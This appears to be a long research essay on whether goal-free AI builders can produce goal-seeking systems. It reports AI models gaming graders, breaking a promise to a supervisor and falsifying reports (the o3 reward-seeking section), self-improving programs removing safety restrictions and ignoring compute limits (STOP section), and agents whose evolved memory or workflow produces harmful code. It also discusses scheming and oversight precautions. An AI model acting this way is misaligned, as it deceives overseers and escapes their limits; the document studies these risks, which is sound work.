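People usually want a result more than they want advice. Someone who asks for a route wants to reach the destination and would prefer not to drive. Human approval also limits how much a system can speed up. If human review takes half the time of each decision at a trading firm, making everything else instantaneous only doubles the firm's speed. A competitor that removes the reviewer can decide much faster.

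Gwern gives the history of "advanced chess", in which people and chess programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later, people mainly picked from the programs' suggestions. Eventually the human players were losing games through their own mistakes, sometimes by clicking the wrong square. A reviewer who similarly can't judge an AI's suggestions adds little safety, because they will either approve the suggestions or make them worse.

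Gwern's less familiar argument is that a system learns more efficiently if it can choose what to learn from. It might decide which part of an input to focus on, how long to think, which examples to train on, which experiments to run, or how to design its own network. In medical trials, for example, researchers who analyse results as they arrive and choose when to stop can often finish with a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs. An AI that makes such choices should therefore become more intelligent as well as more useful.

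Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only report an answer, so it can match the tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. It also compares only performance, so a company that weighs the risk of harmful actions could rationally prefer the tool.

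The argument about learning seems right for experiments but weaker for the other cases. A network that selects which words in a sentence to process is making a choice in Gwern's sense, but the choice isn't based on predicted effects in the world. One service can also pick the training examples for another and be scored on the second service's test errors. Drexler's collection already includes services like these, so it can get many of the same benefits without a unified agent. It can't get all of them when the necessary information, such as how people will use a new assistant, comes only from acting.

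Drexler accepts that competition will give AI systems control of fast decisions, such as those in a market or on a battlefield. He expects people to keep control of strategy, where the quality of a decision matters more than its speed. There, an AI that could make good decisions could just as well suggest good options for people to choose from. He also thinks leaders will want to keep their authority.

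This may be true of the leaders, but their competitors and shareholders may see it differently. Ngo describes a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on the way another AI carries it out. The company then has little reason to employ a human in the job. It might merge its AI services into a single system and tell that system to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than the other threats.

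Timing also matters, because Drexler hopes that responsible groups will have superintelligent services before anyone has a superintelligent agent, and will use them to prepare defences. In the discussion of Shah's summary, Dai asked why somebody wouldn't assemble the services into an agent as soon as they existed. Shah suggested that long-term planning might be harder to automate than other tasks and so arrive later. Dai found that plausible but noted that Drexler did not seem to make the argument himself.

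### What language models changed

Language models have since provided a partial test. Drexler had imagined specialised systems for different services, but one model can translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code, and developers give it a particular role through further training or a written prompt. Ngo and Shah were closer to the truth about this. Drexler has acknowledged that such models significantly, though not decisively, weaken his argument that a single general system would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. He also now thinks that general agents may be easier to build than he expected, and that people will probably build them even though services have made them less valuable.

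General models also remove one of the protections in the translation example. Drexler relied on keeping unnecessary information out of a service during both training and use, and developers who adapt a general model can do so only during use. A translator adapted from a general model still receives one leaflet at a time, but it can already write programs, persuade people, and play the part of an agent with harmful aims.

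Gwern's prediction about incentives has held up well. Within a few years, AI companies turned language models into agents by training them further and adding scaffolds. By 2026, people were giving these agents access to web browsers, email and their own files, and letting them write and run software with little supervision.

The prediction about learning has been less accurate. Language models acquired their broad knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting or choosing what to read. Gwern had allowed for something like this, calling reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Developers have largely added reinforcement learning only after the model already knew a great deal. A system can therefore learn enough to write useful programs before anyone makes it an agent, though developers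 who keep it that way give up whatever the agent would have earned.

Drexler still considers a powerful unified agent riskier and harder to develop than an equally capable organisation of AI systems with separate roles. A company could build such an organisation from a single language model by running one copy to propose designs, another to criticise them and a third to test the result. This would be cheap, and people could read the messages between the copies. But copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. The company would have to pay for separate training to get critics that differ in more than their instructions.

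## Training as a process without goals that builds systems with goals

A process without goals already builds the language models in such an organisation. Developers choose a neural network's layout, some data and a measure of error, and an algorithm called gradient descent sets the billions of weights that determine what the network does. Companies use this algorithm to build agents, even though it is about as far from an agent as a builder can be.

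### One step of training

Gradient descent repeats one small calculation a very large number of times. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, *w*. The input is 2, the correct output is 6 and *w* starts at 1, so the network outputs 2. The loss, which measures the error, is (2 − 6)² = 16. The algorithm calculates how steeply the loss changes with *w*, which is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that raising *w* lowers the loss. The algorithm multiplies this slope by a small fixed number, say 0.05, and subtracts the result from *w*, which becomes 1.8. The network now outputs 3.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. The algorithm then moves on to the next example.

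Training a large network means doing the same calculation for every weight at once. In reinforcement learning, where there may be no correct output to compare with, the model makes several attempts at a task, a grader (often an automatic program) scores them, and the update makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

Gradient descent does not choose its updates for their effects on the world, because nothing in its calculation predicts what the finished network will do when people use it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it, and counts learning algorithms as optimisers. By that definition gradient descent has an objective, but the objective only concerns scores during training,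 so gradient descent, like a route planner, has no preferences about the outside world.

### Products that search

An optimiser can produce something that isn't an optimiser. A person searched for a shape that would keep water in a bottle, but the resulting bottle cap doesn't search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues think image classifiers are generally like this too. However, a network could also learn to run its own search, as a planner does, and they call such a network a mesa-optimiser. It has the objective it uses to compare plans because networks with that objective scored well in the situations that came up during training, not because anyone wrote it down.

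In their example, an agent gets a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and every door it meets during training is red. An agent that learns to reach doors therefore earns the same reward as one that learns to reach red things. If developers later put the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that learned to reach red things will navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors. This is more worrying than ordinary incompetence because the agent is still good at getting what it aims for.

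Evolution also builds things without having goals, and Hubinger and colleagues use it as an analogy for training, though they don't expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny. Evolution selects organisms for passing on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, just follow habits that evolution has tuned. But people can plan for situations their ancestors never faced, and some plan not to have children.

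#### When search pays

Why would training find a network that searches, if it could find one with good habits? Hubinger and colleagues answer with a simple model. They measure the work of optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training supplies *P* bits in total. If the environment contains *N* kinds of situation that each need a different policy, training has to divide its work among them. A network that searches can instead apply *x* bits of its own to whichever situation it is in, but training must first spend *f*(*x*) bits to produce that ability. The work applied to each situation is then:

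(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 100 bits, and producing the ability to search, which is worth 10 bits in each situation, uses 40 of them. With two kinds of situation, a network of pure habits gets 100/2 = 50 bits for each, while one that searches gets 60/2 + 10 = 40. With four kinds, both networks get 25. With twenty, the network of habits gets 5 and the one that searches gets 13. Training therefore favours search more as the tasks become more varied.

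A preference for simple networks has a similar effect. The list of turns through one long maze may take more space to store than a general method for solving mazes, so training might produce the general method even if it uses only one maze.

Developers can make some choices that make learned search less likely. Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a system trained on that game doesn't need to learn search. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on computing time to discourage search, which supports Drexler's idea that optimised services have no spare time to make plans of their own. They also suggest, with Drexler's services in mind, that developers could train many systems on narrow tasks. But a general assistant has to handle a huge variety of requests, most of which involve people. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that such tasks make learned search more likely,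 because a system that can model how people pursue goals may be able to use the same machinery to pursue its own.

#### From theory to experiments

All this was theoretical in 2019. Hubinger and colleagues thought the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers. They also said it would be hard to tell, because nobody had a precise definition of an optimiser or a reliable way to see inside a network.

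There is now better evidence that training can produce networks that plan without a built-in planner. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained simple recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, to survive in simulated landscapes where they had to explore and remember patches of food. The networks developed organised exploration, detailed memories of the patches and implicit planning. The researchers needed methods borrowed from neuroscience to detect this. The result doesn't show whether the planning serves the wrong end.

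An earlier experiment does show training producing the wrong goal. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still ran competently to the edge. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, though "goal" may overstate it, since the network could simply have learned to move right without comparing any plans. The error is also easy to correct in principle, because developers can vary the coin's position during training so that running to the right no longer reliably earns the reward.

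### Models that aim at their grader

That remedy fails if the unwanted goal is the score itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model gets the coin wherever developers put it, as long as the grader checks for the coin. During training it behaves just like a model that does what its developers intend, except where the grader makes mistakes, and there it scores higher.

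To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They trained a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then wrote code. If *R* is the share of programs in a given style, the measure of reward-seeking is:

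*R*(grader likes it, users don't) − *R*(users like it, grader doesn't)

A positive difference means that the model favors the grader. The two parties' preferences must conflict, because when Højmark and colleagues described only one party's preferences in early trials, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. The researchers chose trivial styles, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither was better. As a check, they trained three models to please a known party. The method usually identified the right one, although a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly toward the grader in three of the four tests.

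The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an imaginary European law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set any two of those other parties against each other, so the model had come to give more weight to something about the grader in particular.

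A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and it could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of runs in which it did so:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
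| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late version was therefore most dishonest when it believed its developers wanted honesty, and it sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, produced the same pattern.

I think this is the best evidence so far that a training process without goals can produce something like a goal. A model that breaks a promise because it expects a better score is choosing an action for its outcome. But the experiment doesn't show how far the model would go for a score, or whether it values the score for its own sake. The increase over training was also unclear in some comparisons on two of the four main coding tests, and the models were training versions of o3 that had not been through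 safety training.

The effect is not universal, either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards (RLVR). This was one person's course project, so it is weaker evidence than the o3 result, but it is a reason for caution about treating reward-seeking as inevitable.

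#### What the reward strengthens

Models that had learned to cheat on tests were much more sensitive to the grader. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained to cheat. The same comparison for Kimi K2.5 gave 2 and 15 points, so the size of the effect varies a lot.

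Training a model on cheating may also lead it to misbehave in other ways. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that training on open cheating makes models misbehave on prompts unlike those in their training. Developers can partly prevent this by telling the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, so that it isn't rewarded for doing something they appear to forbid. Developers therefore have to consider the instructions they give in training as well as which actions their grader rewards.

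The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to predict which behaviours reinforcement learning will strengthen. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction π of the model's attempts, and those attempts beat the average score by *Ā* (in standardised units), then after each batch of training the behaviour's log-weight, which governs how likely it is, changes by

Δθ = κη × π × *Ā*

where κη is a constant for the training method. At the same advantage, a behaviour present in 10% of attempts gains weight ten times as fast as one present in 1%. A behaviour that never occurs gains nothing, however much reward it would have earned. The developers fitted the constant on a single run, and a related equation then predicted gains in reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

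The same formula applies to honest work and cheating. The two differ in how often they occur at the start and how well they score. Developers can measure these differences before a long training run, as long as they can recognise the behaviour when it appears.

Varied training tasks may favour reward-seeking in the same way that they favour search. Training reinforces a trick for one type of task only when that task comes up, but working out what the grader wants is useful on almost every task. In the mathematical toy model described in the post *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate, even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts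 that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Developers who move the coin around to remove narrow wrong goals are also adding variety, which may strengthen the broad goal of seeking reward.

### A trait hidden in numbers

A cautious developer might allow a builder to output only data, so it would supply examples for training a better assistant instead of a program for one. People could read the examples and discard any that look suspicious. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found a problem with this, which they named subliminal learning.

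In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept 10,000 answers that contained only correctly formatted numbers. They then trained a "student" model on these answers, without the instruction about the animal, and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher told that it loved wolves, one version of the student mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers, and another in 97.9%.

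#### Why the starting weights matter

A tiny network with two weights, *u* and *v*, shows how this can happen. Suppose its tendency to write a certain number is *u*, and its tendency to mention wolves is *u* + *v*. Raising the teacher's *u* by 1 makes it both write that number and mention wolves more often. A student that starts with the teacher's original weights and learns only to match the teacher's numbers will also raise its *u* by 1, so it will mention wolves more often too.

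If the student instead comes from a different network, in which the tendency to mention wolves is *v* − *u*, learning the same numbers makes the student mention wolves less. The numbers contain traces of a change to one particular set of weights, not a message about wolves that any reader could decode.

The same reasoning applies to larger networks if the changes are small. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how the network's outputs change with each weight. If the student starts from the teacher's original weights and learns to match its outputs by squared error, its first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The dot product of that step with Δ is |*J*Δ|², which is never negative, so the student's first step can't move it away from the teacher. This holds whatever the training examples are about. The argument requires shared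 starting weights, and Cloud and colleagues did not see traits pass between models with different origins.

#### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues found that transmission depends heavily on the training method. They used LoRA, which adapts a model efficiently by leaving its original weights alone and training a small addition to them. The addition's rank sets how much it can change the model. With the usual system prompt for the Qwen model they studied, the effect for wolves peaked at 50.4% at rank 32 and had fallen to 10.3% by rank 512. It disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. For some animals, transmission never occurred.

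The system prompt mattered just as much. The student that reached 97.9% had trained with one describing it as ChatGPT. When the researchers asked it the same questions under a prompt describing it as Qwen, it mentioned wolves in only 0.9% of answers. They conclude that subliminal learning is too unstable to pass on behaviour reliably.

That conclusion is reassuring about accidents but less reassuring as a basis for a safety case. Developers use LoRA widely. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, using a training service whose methods OpenAI doesn't disclose. An effect that appears only under one system prompt could easily escape a test that uses another.

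If a builder has no goals, it has none to pass on in this way. The experiments matter more when developers only believe that a builder has no goals, because they can't confirm this by reading the data it produces. A builder made from an ordinary language model may also share its starting weights with the assistant it is helping to train. Developers could choose an assistant with a different origin, which should prevent this kind of transfer, but they would still have to worry about what the examples openly teach. For example, a builder without goals might supply thousands of records of a salesperson at work, and an assistant trained on them could become very persistent at selling.

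### Whether prediction alone produces goals

Most of this evidence concerns reinforcement learning. Training a model only to predict a fixed body of text seems much safer because it never rewards the model for steering events. A model trained on records of past bank failures, for example, can't improve its score by causing new ones. Bengio's group goes further and argues that few of the predictors that fit the data are dangerous.

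A predictor can go wrong without acquiring a goal. The pneumonia classifier that Højmark and colleagues mention learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of detecting signs of the disease. That could harm patients, but the classifier had no goal that would lead it to resist correction or seek out easier patients.

A model trained to predict may still learn to search. Hubinger and colleagues concentrate on reinforcement learning but think that optimisation could in principle arise in any network capable of expressing it. To predict the next move in a record of an expert chess game, a model may have to look for good moves. To predict what an ambitious person will write, it may need some representation of ambition. A model can represent a goal without pursuing it, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer. But if a model has already learned to search and to represent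 goals, later reinforcement learning needs only to strengthen these abilities. According to the Beam formula, a behaviour that the model already produces sometimes, because it imitates people, is easier to reinforce.

#### Counting possible goals

People who expect training to produce bad goals often rely on a counting argument. As *counting arguments in ai safety* explains, this type of argument holds that if there are many more Xs than Ys, we are much more likely to get an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to AI, the argument is that many goals would lead a capable model to behave well during training, and most of them aren't what the developers wanted. A model might even behave well only to avoid being changed, so that it can pursue some unrelated goal later, which researchers call scheming. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, so there seem to be far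 more possible schemers than honest models.

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. Suppose a network has learned to sort pictures into ten categories and must now label 100 new pictures. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to label them, and only one is entirely correct. If every labelling consistent with the training pictures were equally likely, the network would do no better than chance. But networks often label new pictures very well. Gradient descent doesn't draw at random from everything that fits the data, so the number of possibilities is little evidence of which one it will find.

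I think this reply is right about the simple version of the argument. Counting goals equally is a poor model of training, for much the same reason that shuffling rewards among states is a poor model of how developers choose goals. But the reply doesn't show that training finds the goal developers want. Langosco and colleagues' agent ran to the right, and the late version of o3 broke its promises when it believed the grader would reward that. There are also other arguments for scheming, including that simple goals are easier for training to find. By Belrose and Pope's criticism, anyone who argues that dangerous predictors are rare also has to explain how training weighs the possibilities, because the number of dangerous predictors doesn't by itself show how likely training is to produce one.

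The experiments on reward-seeking are more useful than either count because they measure what a particular kind of training strengthens. A builder with no goals could answer a request for a better assistant with either of two training plans. One is to train the assistant to predict a fixed collection of text, which may give it no goals of its own, though it will know a lot about people's goals. The other is to reward the assistant for high user ratings over thousands of varied tasks, which will encourage both learned search and the pursuit of whatever produces high ratings.

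## Language-model systems that write their own tools

Training changes a model's weights, and nobody can read billions of numbers to see what changed. Since 2023, researchers have also built systems in which a language model improves its scaffold, the code around it, while its weights stay the same. People can at least read that code before they run it.

Most of these systems use the same loop:

1. A language model reads a program and proposes a change to it.
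2. Ordinary code runs the changed program on test problems and gives it a score.
3. The system keeps the new version if it scores well enough.
4. The loop starts again from a version that the system kept.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, including its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Each round of self-improvement replaces Σ and leaves θ unchanged.

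The loop resembles Karnofsky's plan for a tool that improves itself in rounds. The main difference is that an automatic score replaces the person who would have considered each suggestion.

### Improving the improver

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, by Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), describes an early system of this kind. It uses a short program called an improver, which takes some code and a way to score it, prompts GPT-4 for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also code, the researchers could use it to improve itself.

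Let *I*(*u*, *s*) be the code that improver *I* returns when it starts from code *s* and uses the scoring function *u*. The improver's own score, *M*(*I*), is the average of *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*)) over a set of tasks. Each round then applies the current improver to itself:

*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ(*M*, *I*ₜ)

The main task was a puzzle about strings of ten 0s and 1s. Each string has a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of its digits contains an odd number of 1s, and some of the labels are wrong. A program has to work out the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the average score on new puzzles rose over the first three rounds. Zelikman and colleagues then took an improver that had been through four rounds and tried it on five other problems without adapting it:

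| Problem | Original improver | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A string puzzle from a programming competition | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying many logical conditions at once | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network into two parts | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The original puzzle without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The rewritten improvers used more elaborate search strategies, such as keeping several good solutions and building on each. The loop didn't work with weaker models. Only 12% of GPT-3.5 runs produced an improvement of at least 3%, and the average score fell. Scores also fell with Mixtral, an open model.

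GPT-4's weights and the scoring functions were fixed, and the process ended after a set number of rounds, as Karnofsky had suggested. Some of the new programs still gamed the score or removed limits that the researchers had set. They removed a safety restriction in fewer than 1% of 10,000 attempts, and a written warning did not significantly change that rate. Zelikman and colleagues noticed that programs which ignored limits on computing did better, so the improver favoured them. That explanation requires only that the score leave something out, not that the model want more computing power.

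### Improving the software that trains the model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, usually improves a program its user supplies rather than its own scaffold. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system keeps a population of programs and uses a language model to alter some of the better ones. An evaluator, typically also supplied by the user, scores the resulting candidates. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system compiles and ranks the candidates and adds only the best correct ones to the population.

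Google also used AlphaEvolve on software that its own models depend on. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix-multiplication kernels, which are small programs that run constantly during training. Novikov and colleagues, who built AlphaEvolve, reported that one of its kernels ran 23% faster than the previous version. This cut the training time of Gemini, the family of models that writes AlphaEvolve's proposals, by 1%.

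This is self-modification only in a weak sense. A faster kernel makes the next model cheaper to train, but it should not change what the model learns. Engineers can also decline to install the kernel, and it is unusually easy to check because a slower program can confirm the result of a matrix multiplication.

For other tasks, designing the score can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. They were working on mathematical and scientific problems, where success is usually easier to define than it is for an assistant.

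### An agent that edits its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrites its own scaffold. The system tests its changes, unlike the Gödel machine it is partly named after, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial.

The first agent consists of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that have high scores and have produced few new agents. The chosen agent examines the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting agent attempts ten programming tasks, then more if it does well enough.

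On SWE-bench, a test that uses problems from real software projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were fairly mundane. For example, the editing tool could now display selected lines and replace particular pieces of text, and the agent began to make several attempts at a task and ask a model to choose the best. These features also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in developing them. It solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the final one.

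Two comparisons show that the gains depended on letting modified agents make further changes and on choosing which version to modify from the archive. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed. When the system always modified its latest version, one bad change made later improvements harder.

The agent could not alter the model, the tests, the archive or the rule for choosing which agent to modify next. It ran in an isolated environment with time limits and restricted network access. Zhang, Hu and colleagues monitored the changes and recorded each agent's ancestry, so they could stop a run or go back to an earlier version. They found no evidence of harmful behaviour, which is mildly reassuring, but the score measured only coding ability. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

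Unlike Karnofsky's plan, the Darwin Gödel Machine includes a test of every new version, but only of whether it can program.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure, designed for programming, to tell each agent what to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put that procedure into the code that the system can rewrite. A hyperagent is a single program that does a task and modifies itself, including the part that makes the modifications.

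They tested it on two tasks besides programming. One was to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, and the other was to write reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores over five runs, on test tasks that the systems had not used for improvement:

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
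| Hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagent with a fixed improvement procedure | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagent without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The first agent scored zero on paper decisions only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so measuring from that score exaggerates the gain. The hyperagent's lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant. On the full Polyglot test, the hyperagent improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the older system.

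More importantly, the hyperagents became better at making improvements. They gave themselves a lasting memory and ways to track their own performance. When the researchers moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, the hyperagents produced much better agents within 50 rounds. The original improvement procedure typically produced no gain in as many rounds. Even so, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

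People still controlled the model, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the choice of which version to modify next. In preliminary experiments, the system could improve how that choice was made.

Other recent designs change different parts of the loop. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) is designed to diagnose an agent's failures better without running more tests. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), an agent can rewrite its entire scaffold, but a fixed interface calls the model, executes the commands and records the whole run. Keeping this interface fixed seems a sensible way to keep control, because developers should be able to stop and inspect a run however much of the scaffold the agent has changed.

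Live-SWE-agent offers less opportunity for checks of this kind. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how the agent develops new tools while working on a task. A new tool can therefore be used before anyone has tested it on other problems.

### Whether the systems protect their power to change themselves

Like the planner in Armstrong's argument, the self-improving systems kept the ability to modify themselves, and hyperagents extended it. But the rules their developers set are enough to explain why.

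The Darwin Gödel Machine adds a new agent to its archive only if the agent can still edit code. A line of agents that loses this ability ends, whether or not the agents value being able to edit code. The rule would hardly be necessary if agents reliably protected the ability. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) also warns that systems which rewrite their own optimiser need strict isolation, so that the search doesn't break itself. The need for these precautions is weak evidence against a drive to preserve self-modification, though an agent could have such a drive and still damage the ability by accident.

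A successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine selects for self-improvement more directly, by judging an agent on the performance of its descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* explains that the agent with the best score now does not always lead to the best agents later. Judging agents by their descendants can favour those that are good at self-modification, even if no agent plans for its descendants.

The hyperagent experiments are closer to Armstrong's argument. The researchers asked the model to modify any part of the code and told it how many rounds remained. The model could therefore have reasoned that better improvement tools would help later in the run. That would be instrumental reasoning in service of the assigned task, much like the charity planner's preference for an alterable agent. But the scores alone can't show whether the model reasoned this way or wrote various plausible features,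 some of which happened to help.

A more direct experiment would offer an agent a change that raises its score but removes its ability to edit itself. An agent that optimizes only its immediate score would accept. An agent that treats self-modification as a means to higher scores would refuse if many rounds remained, but accept in the last round. An agent that refused even in the last round would be giving up a higher score to keep an ability it no longer needed for the task. The main experiments on the Self-Taught Optimizer, the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents didn't include such a choice, so they provide no evidence that these systems seek power over their own code, but they don't rule it out.

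### Safety lost through self-improvement

A system can become less safe as it changes itself, even if it doesn't seek power. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how safety changes when agents build up memories, tools and workflows, or train their own models. They call unintended harmful changes "misevolution".

In one experiment, a programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on SWE-bench and summarised the strategies it had used. In another, an automatic search improved the workflow of an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B, using its score on programming problems. The researchers then asked both agents for harmful code. Finally, they tried a simple fix, which was to tell the first agent to treat its memories only as references and to tell part of the second agent's workflow to consider safety:

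| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Produced the harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Produced the harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The weights did not change in either experiment. This supports the argument in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, 2026) that rules for AI self-improvement should cover changes to the scaffold as well as retraining. Bobadilla-Suarez proposed an experiment to test the argument but did not run it.

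Reading the new scaffold might not have revealed the problem. The improved workflow made three independent attempts at a task and then combined them. The combining step tended to select the most detailed attempt, which could be the most dangerous one if the request was harmful. As with Drexler's services, each part could look acceptable while the combination was less safe.

#### Tools and memories

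To test tool-making, the researchers gave agents built on eight models 25 pairs of tasks. An agent could write a tool for the first task and reuse it for the second, where security mattered. On average across the models, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong. The tool itself was insecure in 34.5% of all second tasks, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely. Checking each tool when an agent creates it would therefore have missed almost half of the failures. The experiment has no earlier version for comparison, so it measures how often agents make or use tools unsafely, not how much safety they lost.

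Agents were also poor at rejecting malicious code from other people. When the researchers hid such code in popular software projects, the most cautious agent refused to turn the projects into tools only 7.28% of the time. Explicitly asking it to assess safety raised the refusal rate to 69.0%.

Memory could also mislead an agent about what users needed. The researchers wrote records of past cases for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of new cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent suggested deep breathing to a person who had been shot. Without the records, none of the models behaved unsafely in these cases.

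Because the researchers wrote these records by hand, the result doesn't show how often such memories would arise naturally. But in a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent's behaviour remained stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety score collapsed by the sixtieth conversation, although a safety test at the fiftieth would have found nothing wrong.

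Self-training reduced safety more gradually. Models that generated their own exercises became less safe even when the exercises contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its original rate.

#### What carries over to a builder without goals

Most of these builders are agents, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about a non-agentic builder. The Self-Taught Optimizer and AlphaEvolve come closest to one, because their models only answer requests for code while ordinary programs run and score the results. But developers had already trained those models to follow instructions, which Bengio's group regards as a way of adding goals.

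A poorly chosen score should cause the same problem with a predictor that has no goals. If the predictor proposed the same workflows and the loop kept those with the highest programming scores, the loop could select the same unsafe one. The results about memory apply less, because they concern agents that learn from how people respond to their actions. A builder that starts afresh with each request has no such history to learn from, though it could still design an assistant that has one.

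### How far automated AI research now reaches

Companies already use AI to do much of the work of building AI. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its model Claude wrote much of that code, while engineers directed and reviewed the work. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

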